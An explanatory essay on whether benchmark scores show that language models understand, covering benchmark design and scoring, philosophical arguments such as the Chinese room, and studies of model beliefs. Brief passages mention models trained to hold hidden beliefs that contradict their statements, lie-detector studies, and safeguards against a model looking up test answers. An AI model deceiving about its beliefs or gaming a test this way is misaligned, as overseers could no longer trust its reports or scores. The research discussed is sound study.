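# Do Benchmark Scores Show That Language Models Understand? What the Tests Measure and How They Should Change

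## Benchmarks, language models and the step from score to understanding

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now score highly on benchmarks made up of university-level and research-level exam questions. People can rarely answer such questions without understanding the subject, so a high score can suggest that the model understands it too. Some people have drawn that conclusion. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* opens with phrases that people have applied to language models, including "near-human levels of comprehension". Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, accept that the scores reflect a real jump in the problems such systems can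 solve, but call it "highly disputed" what the scores reveal about the kind of cognition behind them.

### How developers train a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, one common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. During training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. To produce text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

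No one has to label the text or supply definitions. A model picks up facts about chemistry or history at this stage because they help it predict text. It can complete the line "at sea level, water boils at" with the same words whether it memorized that exact sentence or learned something more general that would also help it answer a differently worded question.

A model trained only to predict the next token continues text, and it may continue a question with another question, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. For problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, a program can replace the raters and reward the model whenever its final answer is right.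 Like most benchmark scores, this reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of how the model reached it.

Developers also train many current models, called "reasoning" models, to work through a problem in writing, often at length, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can build on intermediate results. Keller and Eisenmann report that this improves results on tasks involving logic and relations between things.

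### How researchers build and score a benchmark

By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, an older benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, so it no longer separated them well. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI responded with a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions with short, checkable answers and full explanations. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to two rounds of human review. The current public version has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. An earlier version of the paper, also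 from 2025, gives 3,000, so two scores reported under the same name may come from different sets of questions. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether models do suspiciously better on the public ones.

About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. One computer science question describes a random process that moves around a graph, a network of points joined by edges. The model has to pick which of five classes of graph ensures that the process always ends up equally likely to be in any of its possible states. A person would answer by working out on which graphs the process can reach every state from every other. The scoring rule checks only the chosen letter, and a blind guess has a one in five chance of being right. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many benchmarks in one framework,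 shows how mechanical scoring can be. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the software shuffles the options, reads the letter that the model has written to a file and counts only an exact match as correct.

Other questions require the model to write its own answer. For example, a contributor on ecology asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in the tail muscles of hummingbirds supports. Models may phrase a correct answer in different ways, such as a decimal instead of a fraction, so a second language model compares the final answer with the key. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as this judge, while the Harbor software uses GPT-5. The score therefore depends partly on the judge, which can make mistakes.

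A model's performance on a set of items is the share it gets right, so it changes when the set changes. An ability is something researchers infer about the model itself, and it should hold whichever items come up. A benchmark measures performance, but most people who quote a score are interested in ability.

### From 8% to 74.2%

In Phan and colleagues' own tests, OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the full set, at 8.0%. McKenna's Fortune article *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam* (February 2025) reported the next large jump, by a system that searches the web before it answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

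When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on Humanity's Last Exam, "with tools" meant that the model could search the web, fetch web pages and run code, according to notes on the tests. To guard against the model looking up answers, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam and had another Claude model check the transcripts for signs that an answer had come from such a source. Confirmed cases were marked wrong. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. If tools help Fable 5.2 about as much, they explain only a small part of the 66-point rise since o1, which answered without them.

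Phan and colleagues kept questions because leading models failed them, and they say that the low first scores are partly by design. The 8% is therefore not an estimate of how o1 would do on expert questions in general, and o1 would presumably have scored higher on a set that nobody had filtered against models like it. The rise does show that later models answer most of a set of questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong.

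### Four steps from a score to understanding

Anyone who moves from such a result to the claim that a model understands a subject takes several steps, usually all at once. Written out, they are these:

1. The model scored well on these items.
2. It would score well on similar items.
3. It has the ability the test is named after.
4. It understands the subject as a person with that score would.

A reader can accept the earlier claims and reject a later one, and different evidence bears on each.

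Even the score on these items can be less reliable than it looks. The answer key may contain errors. According to the title of a July 2025 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited by Phan and colleagues, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong. Testers also have to decide how to score questions that a model declines to answer. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam and still set a record of 53%, but its standing fell markedly in comparisons that counted refusals as failures.

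The conditions of the test can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% for that model on a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, used its standard set-up, in which the model can select notes to carry forward. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% for the same model on the same benchmark. The 37-point difference has to come from the conditions: the particular items, the software around the model, the computing budget or some mixture of these. A score reported without its set-up is therefore hard to use even as a record of what happened.

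A model can do well on one set of items and worse on another that looks equivalent. One cause is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. Another is unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

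Random errors alone would cause some of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97 to the fourth power). The best models' results therefore look more like scattered errors than a collapse on reworded questions. The weakest model almost always got at least one of four answers right but met the stricter requirement only 18.6% of the time, so its best attempts are a very poor guide to how it will do on the next one.

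A model that does well on new items of the same kind may still lack the ability the test is supposed to measure, because the items may contain shortcuts, which are cues that let a model answer correctly without that ability. Researchers call the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure its construct validity. A benchmark's name can obscure this problem. The last two letters of MMLU stand for "Language Understanding", and GLUE, an older benchmark that models mastered within a few years, is short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. The names alone don't show that either test measures understanding.

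Phan and colleagues claim only that a high score on their exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions. They say it would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) goes further and says the rise in scores shows only that models have "gotten better at the kinds of questions the exam contains". That claim needs evidence that the gains don't extend beyond such questions, and there is some. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of capabilities. But office work requires much besides academic knowledge, so a model could fail at it and still have the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

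**Understanding as a person would.** Examiners rely on assumptions about people that they seldom need to state. A student who can solve research-level problems about graphs can also say what a graph is and count the cups on a table. Exams leave out these easier tasks because people who can do the harder ones can almost always do them too. Models can sometimes do the harder tasks but fail the easier ones. One prompt that Kelly and colleagues used shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Several models from different companies answered incorrectly, at a time when such models were helping to prove new results in mathematics.

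How much this counts against understanding depends on what understanding is. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework from Chen, Grimm and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of account. On ability-based accounts, a machine can understand by behaving in the right ways and succeeding on benchmarks. On model-based accounts, it also needs suitable internal representations of the subject, which correct answers cannot show directly. Keller and Eisenmann also warn against concluding that a machine completely lacks an ability because it fails on one type of task. They argue that cognitive capacities come in degrees, in people as well as in machines.

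### Interpretable models, interpretable scores and predictability

The word "interpretable" means different things when applied to models and to scores. A model is interpretable if people can read its workings. Language models are hard to read even though engineers know every operation they perform. The training procedure sets billions of parameters automatically, and neither the parameters nor the training objective reveals what procedure the finished model follows on a given problem. The field of interpretability studies what happens inside models to find out. A score is interpretable if a person can tell from it what the model is able to do. Neither property requires the other, since researchers could in principle trace every step in a small model and still give it a test whose result meant nothing, or have a very informative test for a model whose workings nobody can read.

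Predictability is how well someone can forecast whether a model will get a new item right before running the model on it. Two models can perform equally well but differ in predictability. Suppose each scores 74% on an exam, but one fails all the items that involve a picture and no others, while the other fails at random. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can forecast the first model's result on every new item of the same kind. For the second model, the best forecast is that it will get every item right, which will be wrong about one time in four.

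A model's stated confidence can serve as a forecast of its accuracy, although the model usually gives it together with the answer. The forecast is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning for instance that it is right half the time when it states 50% confidence. Phan and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence in each answer and measured the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For o1 the gap was 83 percentage points. Since o1 got only 8% of the questions right, its stated confidence must typically have been around 90%.

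## Whether giving the right answers is enough for understanding

Philosophers were arguing about the last of the four steps, from having an ability to understanding as a person does, decades before large language models existed. Their usual example was the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Like someone scoring a benchmark, the judge sees only the answers. Some critics argue that a machine could give perfect answers without understanding anything. Others argue that a machine that learned only from text would eventually give bad answers. Test results are much more relevant to the second claim than to the first.

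### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers infer that he did not, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

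Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined doing a computer program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions, along with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he produces answers that they cannot tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. Only this narrow conclusion about programs matters for test scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates it from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems.

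The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and if he doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him could.

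That last inference does not always hold. A Windows computer can run a simulated Mac that opens files Windows cannot, even though the simulated Mac exists entirely inside the Windows machine. Similarly, the man's failure to understand does not show that nothing he is running understands. Searle's second and better answer is that the only reason to credit the memorized system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. But Searle relies on what the man notices about himself, which is also weak evidence about the system. The thought experiment therefore weakens the case for inferring understanding from answers, but does not show that understanding is absent.

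The example also relies on picturing a man leafing through a rule book. To produce one token from a language model with 100 billion parameters, he would need roughly 200 billion arithmetic steps, or more than 6,000 years at one step per second. Searle holds that the details of the program make no difference, but it's hard to have reliable intuitions about whether a process that large would amount to understanding.

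Another objection is that a computer would understand if it sat inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that the camera would only send the man more symbols he could not read. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as machines. But he argues that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, just as making milk depends on particular biology. A computer simulation of lactation produces no milk. He leaves open whether other materials could have the same powers as the brain, but he describes no behaviour that would show that they do.

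### Block's lookup machine

Searle says little about how the program in the room works. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine in full so that nobody could suspect it of hidden intelligence. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not cleverness. He argues against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. The machine would pass any hour-long test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Two systems could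 therefore behave identically in every possible conversation while only one of them thinks. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, though he accepts that Martians with mental mechanisms very different from ours could be intelligent.

The obvious objection is size. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 20 tokens, about the length of this sentence. Each of the 20 positions can hold any of 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible inputs is

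50,000<sup>20</sup> = 5<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>80</sup> ≈ 10<sup>94</sup>.

A table with one entry for each possible input would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, about 10<sup>80</sup>. Each additional token multiplies the number of entries by 50,000. Block made a similar calculation for hour-long conversations, assuming 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences per conversation, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations.

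Most of the 10<sup>94</sup> inputs are gibberish, however, and a table limited to likely English could be much smaller. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, uses an estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of likely texts by about 32. By that estimate, there are fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> likely sentences of 15 words, or roughly 20 tokens. A table of that size would be enormous, but physics does not rule it out. Longer inputs make the table impossible. Shieber takes an estimate that the universe can hold 10<sup>120</sup> bits, raises it to 10<sup>200</sup> to be safe, and finds that even this much storage would run out at about 140 words, less than a minute of speech.

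His later calculations, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), give similar results under different assumptions. A machine the size of the universe that stored one bit in every unit of the smallest volume physicists consider meaningful would last about 37 seconds in a Turing test, or about 27 seconds if its signals also had to cross the machine in time to reply. A sphere with a radius of one mile and a more ordinary storage density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

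The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. If it worked purely by lookup, it could handle inputs of only about nine words. A model that gives good answers to long, varied and unfamiliar questions must be doing something other than looking each one up in a table.

This protects only tests whose questions nobody could have stored in advance. A fixed list needs storage in proportion to its length, and the public questions and answers of Humanity's Last Exam would fit on a phone. Shieber assumes that the tester draws questions at random from the whole space of possible conversations, which benchmark designers don't come close to doing. Under that assumption, a system that could handle less than half of that space would have about a 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> chance of passing more than three quarters of 1,000 tests.

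Block answers the whole objection by saying that his machine needs only to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one possible counterexample defeats such a claim, even if no one could build it. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers pay too little attention to differences of this size. He says that reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book differ so much in quantity that they also differ in kind.

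The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already made this point in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper at a conference. As Block reports it, Dennett holds that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly while avoiding exponential explosion, in which the resources needed multiply with every further step. Block replies first that Dennett has added a condition on what happens inside the system, and so has conceded that answers alone are not enough. His second reply is that the condition is either too weak or too strict. If postponing the explosion is enough, a lookup machine with some clever tricks might qualify by postponing it long enough to pass a test of reasonable length. If intelligence requires avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since brains may also only postpone it.

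The first reply is logically correct, but it barely weakens Dennett's position in practice. Shieber shows that a tester can establish the extra condition without inspecting the machine's internals, using only its answers and a very generous upper limit on its storage. A more serious difficulty is that ruling out lookup does not establish understanding. A short program can add any two 50-digit numbers without a table of the roughly 10<sup>100</sup> possible pairs, and hardly anyone would say that it understands arithmetic. Block gives a more elaborate case, a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body, without a giant table of conversations. He thinks it would not be intelligent, but he admits he has not fully argued for this.

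### The octopus and the parrot

Searle and Block imagine a machine that answers perfectly and deny that it understands or thinks. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), doubt that a machine trained only on text could answer so well. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of language, from meaning, which they define as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Training text contains many examples of *e* but none of *i*, so they argue that a model has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

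In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus sends back "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are. GPT-2, an early language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller sent it a similar plea.

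That example is out of date, because current chatbots give sensible advice in reply to such a message. Bender and Koller considered whether an octopus with enough data might keep up the deception, and answered that it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system that lacks meaning as they define it need not rely on memorization, and the sums above show that models can't be answering long new questions by memorizing such pairs. Either models can learn a good deal about meaning from text, or giving good answers requires less meaning than Bender and Koller supposed.

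They expected the same choice to arise in machine translation. They wrote that if a system trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations to learn from, matched ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested another reading, that accurate translation does not require understanding. Either reading is possible in a single case. But someone who chooses the second every time is no longer predicting what such systems can't do, only defining understanding in a way that excludes them.

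Bender and Koller's argument also covers fewer systems than people often assume, because it applies only to those that learn solely by predicting text. One of their examples is a model trained on the text of Java programs without ever seeing what the programs do, which they say could not learn to run them. They accept that some public code includes tests that state the right output for a given input, and that a learner able to use these would have partial grounding, meaning some connection between the text and what it is about. Developers now also train models with images, human ratings and automatic checks of answers, all of which add information beyond the text. So even if Bender and Koller are right about pure text prediction, their conclusion does not extend to most models now tested on benchmarks.

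In 2021 Bender and her co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", which critics of language models still use. "Stochastic" means involving chance, as a model's choice of the next token does. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, summarize the criticism that models learn only to predict sequences, have no access to the intentions behind the text and intend nothing by what they produce. Keller and Eisenmann think that such arguments from the simplicity of the training objective misunderstand optimization, because a simple objective can produce a model that works in complicated ways.

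Whether a model intends anything is a further question. Piantadosi and Hill distinguish between having an inner representation of what one's words mean, from which the words come, and planning to achieve something by speaking. They think models have the first kind of intention to the extent that the models' internal states have meaning at all. They consider some implicit planning "probable", though less developed than in people.

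### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for, gives a word its meaning. People understand "justice", though it has no visible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. Even an ordinary object such as a postage stamp seems to have no essential physical feature, since a country could issue stamps made of glass or stamps larger than a house. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of a word lies mainly in how its concept relates to others. For example, a student who can use the equation *F* = *ma* has learned something about the meaning of force, mass and acceleration, even though the equation does not define any of them separately.

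If so, text can teach a good deal of meaning. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner can infer some of the relations between those concepts from the text, much as astronomers inferred facts about gravity from the moon's motion. Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that models can learn everything about meaning this way. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. The octopus lacks the part of "coconut" that concerns what coconuts look like, but it may have other parts. Similarly, people knew something about water before they learned that it is H<sub>2</sub>O.

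*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that even a theory based on the roles of words needs some contact with the world. Someone who uses "cat" properly can also apply the word to a cat they see and act accordingly. One answer is that speakers don't need this contact personally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view of Mandelkern and Linzen, who point out that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has used his name. Models trained on that community's texts might inherit reference in the same way. This seems right for many words. Someone who has only read about quinces might fail to pick one out at a market but would still mean quinces by "quince". The argument leaves open how much of a vocabulary can work this way if its user has never perceived anything.

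Piantadosi and Hill hold that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to determine what it means by its words, because neither its architecture nor its training data can settle this. They also count success on tasks, including benchmarks, as partial evidence, since telling a coherent story or answering a factual question requires using many concepts together. However, each correct answer tests only a few of the relations that make up a concept.

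### Grasping connections

By 2022, about half of surveyed researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Mitchell and Krakauer, who discuss the survey in a 2023 review of the debate, argue that there may be different kinds of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

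The idea that there are different kinds of understanding explains how a system might do well on tasks people find hard and badly on tasks they find easy. To be useful, the idea needs criteria for what counts as understanding, because without them any success could be taken as evidence of some kind of understanding.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) find broad agreement among epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts are connected. Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Grimm as seeing how the parts relate. Hills and De Regt connect it with the ability to handle new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different. Someone can know many separate facts about a subject without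 grasping how they connect or having these abilities.

These accounts suggest questions that a tester can ask. For example, someone can memorize that water boils at 100 °C at sea level without knowing why. A person who understands why can explain that water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the surrounding air. They can also work out that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so pasta takes longer to cook there, and that a pressure cooker has the opposite effect. The tester can then change a law of nature and ask whether pasta would cook faster or slower on a mountain if lower pressure raised the boiling point. Someone who understands how pressure affects boiling and cooking can easily work out that it would cook faster, while someone who has only memorized the facts about real mountains would probably get it wrong.

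A model may also have read about mountains and pressure cookers, so correct answers to familiar "what if" questions are weak evidence of understanding. But testers can easily make new ones. If a problem has ten conditions and each can take ten values, it has 10<sup>10</sup> versions, and the tester can pick some at random after the model's training has ended. A model that gets the standard case right but many of the changed ones wrong has probably learned that case without learning the connection, unless the changes also made the questions harder to read or calculate.

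Block's machine would still pass, because its programmers have by definition included a reply to every "what if" question that fits into an hour. This is why the word "grasp" matters in these accounts. Beckmann and Queloz think grasping requires an internal organization that ties the facts together, and they distinguish three levels of this organization: concepts, facts about the world, and the principles that unify those facts. They also argue that one model can rely on such an organization for some tasks and on memorized fragments or crude rules for others. If they are right, researchers have to assess a model's understanding separately for each task.

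### What would change each position

| Position | What would count as evidence of understanding or thought | What test results could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Causal powers equal to those of a brain | Nothing, since he assumes perfect answers from the start |
| Block | Inner processing richer than lookup | With a limit on storage, they can rule out a pure lookup machine |
| Bender and Koller | A learned link between words and speakers' intents | Failure on demanding questions supports their view of text-only models; success counts against it unless they decide that the task required no meaning |
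| Dennett, as Block reports him | Sensible replies to anything, without an exponential explosion | Nearly everything, once a limit on resources is in place |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The right relations between internal states | Partial evidence, stronger when a task requires many concepts together |
| Hills and De Regt, as Beckmann and Queloz describe them | Handling new cases and predicting what would happen if things were different | A great deal, if the questions are new and varied |

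Searle's is the only position here that test results cannot affect at all. They cannot affect Block's logical point either, because no number of correct answers can make a lookup machine logically impossible. But Block also holds, based on common sense and experiments in psychology, that people are not lookup machines, and the same sort of evidence can count for or against a particular model. A strict behaviourist, who identifies intelligence with giving sensible replies, could change their verdict on a model because of test results, but not because of any discovery about its inner workings.

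Searle's claim could still be true even though test results can't settle it, because it concerns what programs are rather than how well they perform. The man in the Chinese room never blunders over easy questions, so a chatbot's blunder doesn't support Searle's argument, though people sometimes cite one as if it did. The blunder is evidence for a different claim, that the model lacks some ability that people with its score would have.

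## Whether a model that answers correctly knows the answer

A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns full marks even though the guesser didn't know the answer. On the traditional account, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it and they have good reason to believe it. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that even this may not be enough. A standard example is a person who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. They have good reason for their belief, but it is true only by luck. Some philosophers therefore require that knowledge come from a reliable process. In 1973, for example, David Armstrong compared some kinds of knowledge to the readings of a good thermometer, which match the temperature because of how the thermometer works.

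A benchmark checks only whether an answer is true, or at least matches the answer key. To check the other conditions for knowledge, testers need to find out whether the model has anything like a stable belief and whether it reached the answer in a way that usually leads to the truth. Good reasons are harder to check, because a model can write a sound argument for an answer that did not depend on that argument.

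### Stable answers

The simplest way to test whether a model believes its answer is to ask again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If one of the guesses had been right, a benchmark would have marked it correct, even though the model had no settled answer that could count as a belief.

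*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses this test to define a model's "default belief" as what it says consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers check for it by sampling five answers to each question. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models tend to answer related questions more consistently, though it acknowledges that people still dispute whether models have beliefs.

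Rewording is a harder test than repetition. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous. When the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question, the model answered no. In another example, it replied that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed false answer to the "do you know" version. A benchmark that used only one wording would have missed both inconsistencies.

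### Looking for a truth signal inside the model

Researchers have also looked for beliefs in the model's internal activity. At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that, in this case, tries to predict from those numbers whether a statement is true. Burns and colleagues trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction in the model's internal states that gave the two opposite verdicts. Marks and Tegmark later found such directions in several families of models, and a direction fitted to one kind of fact also worked on others. If a model's internal states represent a statement as false while its output asserts it, that looks a lot like a belief that differs from the output.

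Later results are less encouraging. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its full title. The researchers used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between the model's internal states for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how far their internal states lay in that direction. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, this method ranks the right one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It does better than using the probability the model gave each answer, but it still makes many errors.

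Probes also often fail outside the conditions they were built in. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that they carry over poorly between layers of a model, between instructions and from easy to harder tasks. A few extra steps of computation make them much worse. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Every detector based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. A second model that read the first one's written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

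Even a very accurate probe would not settle whether a model knows the answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a probe might detect how often people assert a statement, which matches the truth for most textbook facts. Nor is coherence, since a novel can be coherent without being true. Use is the hardest standard to meet, because researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the model's answers change with it.

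### The reversal curse

A model may give a stable and accurate answer only when the question comes in a particular form. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in models trained on statements of the form "A is B" and reported in *The Reversal Curse*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities and paired them at random, so the models' earlier training could not help. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After training on such sentences, which put the name first, a model given a description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

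If testers had asked only questions that named Daphne Barrington, the model could have scored perfectly, and they would have concluded that it knew who directed the film. People have a milder form of this weakness. Someone who knows a poem by heart can usually continue from any line but may struggle to recall the line before it. Still, a person who can say what Daphne Barrington directed can nearly always say who directed the film.

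The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in text. GLM got about 80% of the reversed questions right and Llama got none, although a changed training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. They argue that more text alone would not solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely and many may appear in only one order.

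Current models can also work around a failure to recall a fact in reverse. A model that searches the web can find the sentence and read it in either direction. A reasoning model can list likely directors and check what each one made. These methods help the model answer the question without necessarily changing how it stores the fact. Training in both directions may also teach a model two separate associations instead of one fact that it can use either way, and correct answers to both questions wouldn't show which it had learned.

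### Telling belief from knowledge

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests a related question, whether models grasp what knowledge is. Its benchmark, KaBLE, puts each of 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half false, into 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. The 15 models tested got this right 92.1% of the time when X was true but only 54.4% when it was false. When another person held the false belief, they were right 80.7% of the time.

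The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on the user's true beliefs to 64.4% on the user's false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. But according to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), the newer models' accuracy on other people's beliefs fell by only 1.6% when those beliefs were false. They probably could not do this well if they were unable to tell a belief from a fact.

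*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) offers a better explanation, which it calls task confusion. Models often check whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. The paper tested ten models with openly available weights on 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". On false claims, models answered correctly 25.1% of the time when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, compared with 75.8% when they did not.

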